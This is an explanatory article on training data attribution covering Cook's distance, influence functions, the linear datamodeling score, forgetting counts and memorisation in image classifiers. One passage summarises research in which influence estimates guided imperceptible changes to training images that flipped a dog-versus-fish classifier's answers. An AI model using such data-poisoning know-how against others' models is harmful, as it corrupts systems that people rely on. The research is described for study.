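# Finding the training examples that drive a neural network: influence functions, forgetting events and SGD noise

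## What it means for a training example to matter

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections computed from a collection of examples. Every example affects the weights, but no weight belongs to any one example, and the finished network has no record of which examples led to a given answer or which were mislabelled. People want this information mostly for practical reasons. A developer whose classifier fails on a particular photograph wants to find the data responsible, and someone who maintains a dataset wants to find its errors without rereading all of it.

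### How a small classifier learns

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection used to train and test networks that sort photographs into ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. It has 50,000 small colour pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Each training example is a picture paired with a label, the class that somebody recorded for it. Learning from such pairs is called supervised learning.

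Given a picture, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per class. The loss measures how badly these fit the label. For classifiers, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss is computed from the label even when the label is wrong. If a picture of a frog is labelled "truck", the answer "frog" incurs a high loss, and training pushes the network towards "truck".

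The push comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The loss rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, so training moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 pictures for every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with a small random batch of pictures, a minibatch, and a number called the learning rate sets the length of the step:

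new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the minibatch

One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) give a recipe for training a small ResNet-9 network with minibatches of 512 pictures, 24 epochs, and a learning rate that rises from zero to 0.5 over the first five epochs and then falls back to zero. This takes roughly 2,300 steps on the full training set. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run.

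### Two questions that sound alike

Suppose a trained network correctly classifies a test photograph of a sailing boat as a ship, and we want to know what caused that output. The photograph is the query. Suppose also that training picture 17,204 shows a frog but is labeled "truck". We can ask whether the network would have classified the sailing boat differently if picture 17,204 had been missing from the training set. This counterfactual question always concerns a pair, a training example and a query. We can also ask whether picture 17,204 is itself hard to learn, unlike the other training examples, or mislabeled. The answer is a score for the example that doesn't depend on a query.

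Good and bad training examples alike can matter a lot or very little.

A network like this one can fit almost any label given enough epochs, so it will probably learn to answer "truck" for the mislabelled frog. But nearly 5,000 other frogs in the collection carry the right label, and they keep the network accurate on frogs in general. The wrong label harms the network's answers on that picture and perhaps on a few similar ones, which don't include the sailing boat. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found that the training pictures with the largest estimated effects on a query, helpful or harmful, consistently look like it.

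Wrong labels can still do harm. Ilyas and colleagues also changed the labels of training pictures chosen to affect a particular query. For half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, 35 such changes were enough to flip the network's answer, whereas deletion alone took up to about 200 pictures. The researchers picked the most damaging pictures they could find. Human labelling errors aren't chosen that way, but they aren't uniformly random either. As *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) points out, real mislabelling often depends on the class or on the particular picture, as when annotators mistake cats for dogs more readily than for ships. Errors of that kind cluster, and a cluster close to a query can change the network's answer when a single wrong label can't.

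An influential example may be perfectly good. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) searched CIFAR-100, an image collection with a hundred classes, for pairs of one training picture and one test picture from the same class. They looked for pairs in which including the training picture raised the chance of a correct answer on the test picture by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test pictures, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training picture. When they retrained without the training pictures from these pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 45% on the 888 test pictures and from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set. Nearly all of the overall loss came from the 888. Some of the pairs are near-duplicate photographs, so part of the effect comes from how the collection was made. Most, however, are different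 photographs of very similar things, and in those pairs the training picture served its intended purpose of helping the network recognize new pictures.

Such pictures cause trouble for anyone who wants to score examples one at a time. An atypical example is a correctly labelled one that resembles few others in the data. The network can't work out its label from the rest of the collection and has to learn it separately, and the same is true of the frog marked "truck". Feldman and Zhang made this measurable with a quantity that amounts to an example's influence on itself:

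self-influence of z = P(network gives z its recorded label, when z is in the training set) − P(the same, when z is left out)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A value near 0 means that the other examples already determine the network's answer, and a value near 1 means that the network has memorised the label. Feldman and Zhang found that the pictures with values near 1 were a mix of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled ones. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) contrasts self-influence with cross-influence, the effect of one example on the predictions for another. The frog has high self-influence and almost no cross-influence on the sailing boat. Self-influence connects the two questions because it is a counterfactual in which the example is its own query, so it gives one score per example.

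An example can be hard for several reasons. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, distinguish mislabelled examples, examples from rare groups and examples from complex groups. One of their mislabelled examples is the film-review sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", which the dataset labels as negative. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* adds outliers, which are inputs outside the range of data that the task covers. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) warns that removing examples because of high loss or low confidence will discard hard, correctly labelled ones along with the errors. Judging by the CIFAR-100 experiment, some of those correctly labelled examples may be the only ones that help the network classify certain test pictures.

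### The leave-one-out effect

The counterfactual question has an exact answer, at least on paper. Remove the example, retrain, and compare. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the influence of a training example as a difference between two measurements, which for a query q and a training set D comes to:

leave-one-out effect of z on q = f(q), after training on D − f(q), after training on D without z

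Here f may be the loss on the query or some other output. A positive effect means that z made the network worse on the query if f is the loss, but better if f measures confidence in the correct class.

Measuring one example's effect by leaving it out and retraining takes one extra training run. Doing this for every example in CIFAR-10 takes 50,000 runs, but the resulting networks can be reused for every query. Ilyas and colleagues could train a ResNet-9 on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. If training on the full set takes twice as long, all 50,000 runs would take about 20 days on one A100, which is tedious but feasible.

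One run per removal reveals very little, because random variation between runs easily hides the effect of a single picture. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating such a difference in accuracy with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example. For σ = 0.1, that means about a hundred runs for each of 50,000 examples, or five million in all. At the same speed, this would take more than five years of computing, and the error would still be large compared with the 0.15 that Feldman and Zhang treated as a notable effect. These figures are for a toy network, and few researchers have the resources to retrain a large language model even once.

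One study estimated the effect of each CIFAR-100 training picture without removing pictures one at a time. It trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training set, so any given picture was present in about 2,800 runs and absent from about 1,200. The difference in average accuracy between the two groups estimates that picture's effect, and the same 4,000 networks can be used for every picture. The result is a picture's average effect within a training set of 35,000, which may differ from its effect within the full 50,000 because the smaller set has fewer similar pictures to substitute for it.

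### The linear datamodeling score

Thousands of training runs are still too many for everyday use, so most attribution methods work from one trained network or a handful and estimate the rest. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls it subjective and unreliable to check these estimates by looking at the pictures a method picks out, since a resemblance between two pictures doesn't establish that one affected the network's answer on the other. The paper proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has since become the standard way to evaluate attribution methods. For a given query, it is computed as follows.

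1. Use the attribution method to give every training example a score for its importance to the query.
2. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
3. Train a fresh network on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the average output on the query.
4. For each subset, add up the scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction of the output.
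5. Rank the subsets by prediction and again by recorded output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation).

The final score is the average over many queries. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order, about 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one, and −1 if its order is reversed. For example, if four subsets have predicted sums of 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.7 and measured outputs of 5.0, 5.2, 4.1 and 3.8, only the top two are in the wrong order. The correlation is then 0.8.

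Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 networks are enough. Using more seeds increases the number of training runs, because each subset is trained once per seed. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, so its total was 100 times the number of seeds per subset. For their CIFAR-10 tests, Vary and colleagues trained on 300 subsets of 25,000 pictures with 40 seeds each, 12,000 runs in total, and measured how strongly each network favoured the correct class on 2,000 queries.

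Testing the scores on subsets takes fewer training runs than removing single examples, because each run tests the scores of all 25,000 included pictures together, while a single removal tests only one. Swapping half of the training set for another half also changes an output much more than deleting one picture does, so the change is easier to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

Adding up scores assumes that examples contribute independently. This is false for two copies of the same photograph, for example, because having either one is enough. But the assumption works remarkably well for random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, fitted one weight per training picture for each query, and predicted the outcome for new subsets by adding up the weights of the pictures in them. Their predictions correlated with the measured averages at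 above 0.99. So additive scores that do well on the LDS exist, at least for this network, but it is difficult to find them without 300,000 training runs.

When training examples interact, the LDS can understate how well a method predicts. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a test with twelve groups of training data, in which a predictor that does more than add up scores reached a rank correlation of 0.164 when its predictions were used directly. The LDS for the same predictor, which keeps only one score per group, was 0.031. The paper also notes that rank correlation doesn't measure size, so a method that overestimates every change tenfold ranks the subsets just as well. A method with a good LDS can still be badly wrong about a particular example, because a large error on one picture barely changes a sum over 25,000.

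### Three families of methods

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining, using the gradients of the training example and the query and the curvature of the loss around the trained network. Forgetting scores count how many times an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified from one check to the next during a single training run. The third family of methods starts from SGD noise, the random difference between the gradient on a minibatch and the gradient over the whole training set. Under suitable conditions, this noise can keep a network from fitting wrong labels at all.

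Researchers can use the LDS to evaluate influence functions because these functions score each training example for a particular query. A count of forgetting events isn't tied to a query, so it has no output to predict. Researchers can test this kind of score by adding errors to the training data and checking whether the score identifies them. Maini and colleagues did this by mislabeling a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images.

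## From regression diagnostics to neural networks, 1974–2017

Statisticians studied how a single observation affects a fitted model long before anyone studied this in neural networks. Influence functions, which machine learning later borrowed, grew out of two lines of work in the 1970s, one on choosing estimators that are robust to bad data and the other on finding the data points that most affect a regression's result.

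### Hampel's influence curve and Cook's distance

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a number, such as the mean or the median. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the robustness of estimators through what is essentially their first derivative with respect to the data. Suppose a tiny fraction ε of the data moves to a single value x. The influence curve gives the resulting change in the estimate, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero. For the mean, this is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away, while for the median it levels off. If the last of the readings 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 is recorded as 15, the mean jumps from 1.3 to 4.0, but the median stays at 1.3. Hampel had listed misplaced decimal points among the "gross errors" in an earlier survey, along with copying mistakes and accidental measurements of a different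 population. The influence curve helps a statistician choose an estimator that resists such errors.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, had a different purpose. The analyst already has a dataset and a fitted regression, and wants to know which data points the result depends on. A common practice was to look for large residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted values. But a point that lies far from the others can pull the line towards itself and end up with a small residual. Leverage measures this pull. It depends only on the inputs and lies between 0 and 1. If a point has a leverage of 0.6, raising its observed value by 1 raises the fitted value at that point by 0.6. Cook combined the two quantities:

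Cook's distance = (t² / p) × h / (1 − h)

Here t is the residual divided by its standard error, p is the number of fitted coefficients and h is the leverage. The result measures how far deleting the point moves the coefficients, relative to their statistical uncertainty. In Cook's illustration, a point with an unremarkable t of 1 and a leverage of 0.9 has the same distance as one with a t of 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25.

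Cook tried the measure on a well-known dataset that relates employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 had the largest studentized residual, but its distance was only 0.23, against 0.61 for 1951. Deleting 1951 would move the coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region, and Cook thought that in an uncomplicated analysis every deletion should stay well within the 10% region. Because 1951 had neither the largest residual nor the highest leverage, a search based only on those would have missed it. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, so the figure may well have been correct but unusual.

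In the same year, Welsch and Kuh offered their own tools for measuring leverage and influence in *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (1977). By 1986 there were so many measures that Chatterjee and Hadi tried to reduce them to three, plus some graphs, in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression* (1986). Cook and Weisberg had connected the two lines of work in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), using an empirical influence function to assess single cases and groups of cases. Cook (1986) was less keen on this connection, writing that the influence curve had helped in designing robust estimators but "may be more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnostics, since it relies on a function of the true distribution behind the data. The derivation used in machine learning requires only a loss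 and a finite list of training examples, not the true distribution.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought influence functions to neural networks. They credit the central formula to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Suppose R(θ) is the average loss over n training examples when the model's weights are θ, and L(z, θ) is the loss on one example z. The idea is to change the weight of z in R(θ) very slightly, work out how the trained model responds, and extrapolate to removing z entirely.

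1. Give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Call the result θ(ε). Ordinary training has ε = 0, and ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which removes z exactly.
2. At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient. This assumes that training has reached a minimum.
3. Differentiate this condition with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The result is H × dθ/dε + g(z) = 0, where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at the trained weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The loss must therefore have second derivatives.
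4. Solve for the response: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z). This requires a Hessian that has an inverse. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss (shaped like a bowl) with positive curvature in every direction. Such a loss also has only one minimum, so retraining can't end up in a different one.
5. Multiply by −1/n to go from a tiny change of weight to removal. The trained weights change by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z). This step extends a slope measured at ε = 0 in a straight line, which is reasonable if no single example carries much weight.
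6. Multiply by the query's gradient g(q) to turn the change in weights into a change in loss, assuming that the query's loss is nearly linear over that distance.

The result is the influence function in the form that most later work uses:

change in loss on q when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

A positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z was helpful. The leave-one-out effect defined earlier has the opposite sign, because it subtracts the loss without z from the loss with z.

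The two gradients measure whether z and the query would move the weights in similar directions. The inverse Hessian then amplifies directions in which the training loss is flat, because removing z can move the weights far in those directions without much increasing the loss on the other examples.

Koh and Liang show how leaving out the inverse Hessian distorts influence estimates. They trained logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. With it, many 7s turn out to be harmful, which resemblance between images alone would not reveal.

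### A regression with three points

A very small regression shows how far step 5 can go wrong. Fit the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), using half the squared error as the loss. The best slope is 23/14, or 1.643. The line passes through 4.929 at x = 3, so the third point has a residual of 1.071, and the gradient of its loss is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. The Hessian of the average loss is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3. Removing the third point should therefore change the slope by about

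(1/3) × (3/14) × (−3.214) = −0.230

which gives 1.413. But the two remaining points lie exactly on y = x, so refitting gives 1.000. The true change is −0.643, and the estimate captures only 36% of it.

The estimate is too small because the third point supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature in the sum. Removing the point eliminates its pull on the line and leaves only 5 units of curvature to resist the change. The influence function includes the lost pull but still divides by 14. Dividing the estimate by one minus the point's leverage corrects this. The leverage is 9/14, so −0.230 is divided by 5/14, which gives the right answer, −0.643. Cook's derivation already contains this correction, which is exact for least squares because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere.

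| Point removed | Leverage | Residual | First-order estimate of slope | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.071 | −0.643 | 1.689 | 1.692 |
| (2, 2) | 0.286 | −1.286 | 1.827 | 1.900 |
| (3, 6) | 0.643 | 1.071 | 1.413 | 1.000 |

The estimate is nearly perfect for the first point and poor for the third. It ranks the three points correctly but underestimates the largest effect the most. This matters because people searching for influential examples want to find points like the third. The second point has a larger residual than the third but moves the line much less.

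The correction matters more often when the model has more coefficients relative to the number of examples. In linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, which is 1 here. With 10 coefficients and 10,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.001, so the correction rarely matters. The average approaches 1 as the number of coefficients approaches the number of examples.

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested the correction on logistic regression, where it is no longer exact. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from several image, email and audio datasets, refitted the model, and compared the actual change with both estimates. The plain influence function typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled version came close almost every time. On a dataset of film reviews with 512 features each, the two estimates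 agreed when reviews far outnumbered features, but the plain one got worse as the researchers discarded reviews. The estimates also agreed under strong L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, because the penalty adds curvature that does not change when examples are removed.

Rescaling amounts to taking a Newton step for each example, which means approximating the loss without that example by a quadratic around the trained weights and moving to the quadratic's minimum. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, Pregibon had already noticed in 1981 that this step is remarkably accurate for logistic regression. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set, such as a car labelled "truck", the plain influence function also underestimated how much removing the copy would change the model's output on the original image.

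### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Early work on influence used tiny datasets. According to Koh and Liang, an example in Cook and Weisberg's 1980 paper had 24 observations and 10 coefficients. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. A 10 by 10 Hessian is therefore easy to invert, but a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

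Koh and Liang get around this with Hessian-vector products. The product Hv of the Hessian and a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v, so a computer can calculate it without forming the Hessian itself. Pearlmutter published a fast method for doing this in 1994. For a single example, it takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient.

Computing the influence function requires H⁻¹ g(q), the vector s that satisfies Hs = g(q). Finding s is slow, but s doesn't depend on the training example, so it needs to be computed only once per query. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product with s. Koh and Liang found s in two ways.

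The first, the method of conjugate gradients, solves Hs = g(q) by minimising ½ s · Hs − g(q) · s, which is smallest exactly where the equation holds. Each iteration needs one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. In theory an exact solution takes as many iterations as there are weights, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

The second is a recursion that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan had published in 2016 under the name LiSSA. It extends a fact about ordinary numbers: if h lies between 0 and 1, then 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …. For h = 0.5 the running total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The version for matrices starts with s₀ = g(q) and repeats

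new s = g(q) + old s − H(i) × old s

where H(i) is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. A single example gives a noisy picture of the full curvature, but it is right on average. Koh and Liang ran t steps of the recursion, repeated the run r times and averaged the results, and they found this much faster than conjugate gradients. The series converges only if the curvature isn't too large, so they scale the loss down where necessary. Flat directions make it slow. With h = 0.01, it takes about 460 terms to come within 1% of the answer.

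Negative curvature is a worse problem for both methods. Where training stops, a neural network's loss may curve downwards in some directions. The quantity that conjugate gradients are meant to minimise then has no minimum, and the terms in the recursion grow instead of shrinking.

Koh and Liang's remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal and so raises the curvature by λ in every direction. A curvature of −0.005 becomes 0.005 if λ is 0.01. This is equivalent to adding L2 regularisation to a quadratic approximation of the loss around the trained weights. Damping also changes the estimate in directions where the curvature was already positive. Where the curvature is 1, damping of 0.01 reduces the inverse by about 1%, but where it is 0.001, the inverse falls from 1,000 to about 91. The choice of λ therefore determines how much the flattest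 directions contribute to the estimate. For much larger networks, researchers later used factored approximations of the curvature such as EK-FAC.

### Comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang first checked the estimates where the assumptions hold. They trained logistic regression to recognise all ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 training images, 7,840 weights and L2 regularisation of 0.01. They picked a test image the model misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each of those images, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, and Koh and Liang report that this held more broadly. LiSSA was also accurate with 10 runs of 5,000 steps, a total of 50,000 single-example products, which is less than one pass through the data. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images.

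A convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, was a harder test. Koh and Liang gave it only 2,616 weights and a tenth of the MNIST training set so that they could retrain it repeatedly. It hadn't reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping term of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss was 0.86.

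A calculation in the paper helps explain why incomplete training needn't ruin the estimates. Close to a minimum, a Newton step after reweighting the training example z has two parts. One continues the unfinished training, and the other is the influence of z. Since the first part is the same whichever example is reweighted, the estimates can still distinguish between examples.

The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about large networks. The model had fewer weights than many regressions, and a correlation of 0.86 doesn't rule out estimates that are consistently too large or too small. After removing an image, Koh and Liang also continued from the trained weights for 30,000 steps instead of starting afresh, so the comparison left out the variation between random seeds. When other researchers tested influence functions on deeper networks from 2019 onwards, they often found much weaker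 agreement.

Koh and Liang also tested influence functions on the hinge loss, a loss without second derivatives that is used in support vector machines. It falls in a straight line and then stays at zero, so its curvature is zero on both sides of the kink. Many neural networks contain units with a similar kink. For a linear support vector machine trained on 1s and 7s, the influence function considerably overestimated the effects of training images because it didn't account for how close each image was to the kink. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but calculated influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the hinge loss. With a much rounder version, the correlation was 0.91.

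In the same paper, Koh and Liang used influence functions to alter training images instead of removing them. They retrained only the last layer of Inception v3, a large image network, to separate dogs from fish, using 1,800 training images. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then targeted each of those 591 images separately, using the estimated influence of each pixel to change one training image too slightly for a person to notice. After retraining, the network misclassified the targeted image in 57% of cases. Changing two training images raised this to 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one of the 591. Training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression, so these results don't show that influence functions work for the whole network.

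### Tracing errors and finding wrong labels

In one application, Koh and Liang traced a model's mistakes to a gap in its training data. They used logistic regression with 127 features and about 20,000 patients to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so that 3 of the remaining 4 were readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients didn't make the cause obvious, as 14 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. But for a randomly chosen misclassified child, the 4 children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

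To find wrong labels, Koh and Liang used self-influence, which puts the same example in both places in the formula:

self-influence of z ≈ (1/n) × g(z) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Self-influence estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were removed from training. It is the gradient-based counterpart of the quantity that Feldman and Zhang later estimated by training thousands of networks. It is never negative when the curvature is positive. In least squares, with half the squared error as the loss, it equals the squared residual times the leverage h. Dividing it by p × s² × (1 − h)², where s² is the estimated variance of the errors, gives Cook's distance. For the point (3, 6), self-influence is 0.74, but removing the point actually raises its loss by 3.93, so the warning about high leverage applies here too.

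Koh and Liang tested self-influence on the Enron1 collection of spam and ordinary emails, using 4,147 for training and 1,035 for testing. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails and trained logistic regression on the words in each email. A simulated reviewer then inspected emails in order of self-influence and corrected any flipped labels. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, this order found more errors for the same number of checks and restored test accuracy faster than checking by highest training loss or at random.

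Unlike the training loss, self-influence also depends on how little the other emails constrain the model's answer, so atypical emails with correct labels can score highly too. The simulated reviewer always knew the true label, which a real reviewer would have to decide by reading each email.

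## Forgetting events and other records of training, from 2018

Self-influence depends on the network at the end of training. By then the network may fit nearly every example, both those it learned in the first epoch and those it kept getting wrong until near the end. From 2018, researchers recorded how the network did on each example during training and used the records to score the examples. Computing these scores doesn't require a Hessian, and most come from ordinary training runs.

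### Counting forgetting events

A network trained on a new task often loses its ability to do an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, asked whether something similar happens within a single task, treating each minibatch as a small task. They defined a forgetting event as a training example going from correctly to incorrectly classified between one update and the next, and a learning event as the opposite change. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it and never misclassifies it afterwards.

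Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it comes up in a minibatch, because the network already has to compute a prediction for it then. Checking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures after every update would take far longer than the training itself.

1. Give every example a count of 0 and a previous result of 0, meaning incorrect.
2. Draw a minibatch and note for each example in it whether the network's answer matches the label (1) or not (0).
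3. If an example's previous result was 1 and the new one is 0, add 1 to its count.
4. Store the new results and update the weights on the minibatch.
5. Return to step 2 until training ends.

Suppose one picture's results over seven checks are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The result falls from 1 to 0 at the fourth check and again at the sixth, so the picture has two forgetting events. Using only the first, third, fifth and seventh checks gives 0, 1, 1, 1, which contains no forgetting events. The shortcut can miss forgetting events but can't add any, so its count is a lower bound.

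An example that the network never learns also has zero forgetting events, even though it is hard. Toneva and colleagues count such examples as forgotten infinitely often, which puts them at the top of the ranking.

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on CIFAR-10, on MNIST and on a version of MNIST with the pixels of every image rearranged in the same way, which makes the digits harder for a convolutional network. The share of training examples that were unforgettable with all five seeds was 91.7% for MNIST, 75.3% for the rearranged version and 31.3% for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, the share was 7.6%.

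Forgetting counts are fairly stable across random seeds. In ten runs on CIFAR-10, the counts from two runs had an average correlation of 89.2%. When the runs were split into two groups of five and the counts were added up within each group, the correlation between the groups was 97.6%. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, Toneva and colleagues copied the network before training and gave the copy shuffled versions of the original's updates, so its weights moved by similar amounts but in meaningless directions. The copy forgot no example more than twice, and it forgot most examples less than once on average. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain high counts, though the control is imperfect because a network that learns little can't forget much.

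### Training without the unforgettable examples

Toneva and colleagues then removed examples from CIFAR-10, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained from scratch. Test accuracy stayed about the same with 30% of the examples removed and fell by less than 0.2 percentage points with 35% removed. Removing examples at random lowered accuracy much faster. They could remove about 50% of the rearranged MNIST and 80% of the original in the same way.

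Another of their experiments helps explain this. They trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable pictures and 5,000 forgettable ones, switching every 20 epochs. While it trained on the forgettable pictures, its accuracy on the unforgettable ones fell only slightly. Its accuracy on the forgettable pictures fell much more while it trained on the unforgettable ones. Apparently the network learns most of what it needs for the unforgettable pictures from the forgettable ones, but not the other way around.

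An unforgettable picture may still affect some queries. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when results on a few test pictures change, and the removed pictures may be dispensable only because similar ones remain.

The ranking also carries over between networks. Many of the same pictures were unforgettable for both a small convolutional network and ResNet18, a standard image network. When Toneva and colleagues used ResNet18's ranking to remove 30% of the training data for WideResNet, a larger network, it performed almost as well as with all the data. On their hardware, ResNet18 took two hours to train and WideResNet took eight. ResNet18's ranking was very stable after 75 of the 200 epochs, and 25 epochs gave a good approximation. Someone who trains only one network still gains little, because getting the ranking takes a separate training run.

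### Wrong labels and rare examples

Toneva and colleagues tested whether the counts reveal labelling errors by changing the labels of a random 20% of CIFAR-10. None of the mislabelled pictures was unforgettable, and the most forgotten pictures were mislabelled. The network forgot the same pictures much less often when they had their original labels. In the unaltered CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten pictures were all in the training set more than once under different labels. One picture of a child appears as both "girl" and "baby". Training on one copy pushes the network away from the label of the other.

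Wrong labels aren't the only cause of frequent forgetting. When Toneva and colleagues left the labels alone and added heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the pictures, those pictures had forgetting counts similar to those of mislabelled ones. The most forgotten pictures in the original CIFAR-10 also include unusual but correctly labelled ones, such as a truck against a brown background. The main objection to cleaning a dataset with forgetting counts is that they don't reliably separate wrong labels from pictures like these, and the same objection applies to using high loss.

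Feldman and Zhang give a reason for keeping atypical examples. They test Feldman's earlier theory that each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, some of them very rare. Memorising the only picture of a rare dog breed may help only with new pictures of that breed, but such breeds can add up. If 1,000 subpopulations each account for one picture in 50,000, together they make up 2% of new pictures. A training algorithm can't distinguish a lone correct example from a lone mislabelled one, so it does better to memorise both.

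The CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier supports this theory, and so do the results on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had an estimated self-influence of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised pictures were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

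Feldman and Zhang describe memorisation in this sense as not directly related to frequent forgetting, and Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, found no correlation between memorisation scores and forgetting counts on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet result is therefore a good argument against deleting every example that a network has to memorise, but it doesn't show that the most forgotten examples are the valuable ones. Toneva and colleagues provide more direct evidence from removing 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at a time. Removing more frequently forgotten pictures generally hurt performance more, but the effect was smaller for the most forgotten pictures, which may include errors and outliers.

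Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster way to compute memorisation scores for CIFAR-100. They trained the network once on all the pictures and then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 pictures with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already learned from every picture, so leaving one out of the last layer's training changed very little.

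### Forgetting after a second round of training

Maini and colleagues proposed a way to tell mislabeled examples from rare ones. They split the training set at random into two halves and train a network on the first half until it classifies every example there correctly. They then train it on the second half alone and check the first half after each epoch. An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch from which the network never classifies it correctly again. If the results for an example are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 means correct, its forgetting time is 5. An early forgetting time suggests that the example's label is wrong.

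Suppose the first half contains the frog labelled "truck". The second half contains many correctly labelled frogs, and every update on them also moves the network's answer for the mislabelled picture towards "frog". A rare picture in the first half resembles nothing in the second, so the updates hardly change the network's answer for it, except through random noise. The network should therefore forget the wrong label before it forgets the rare picture's label.

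Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models trained by gradient descent. At a suitable stopping time, the model probably no longer predicts the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. With unlimited further training it forgets the rare example too, because the solution no longer depends on the first half. It doesn't forget an example from a complex group (a group with weaker distinguishing features), because the second half contains other members of that group. The proof assumes that the second half has no rare or mislabelled examples and that the number of input dimensions exceeds the square of the number of examples. These conditions are far from those of a real dataset, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

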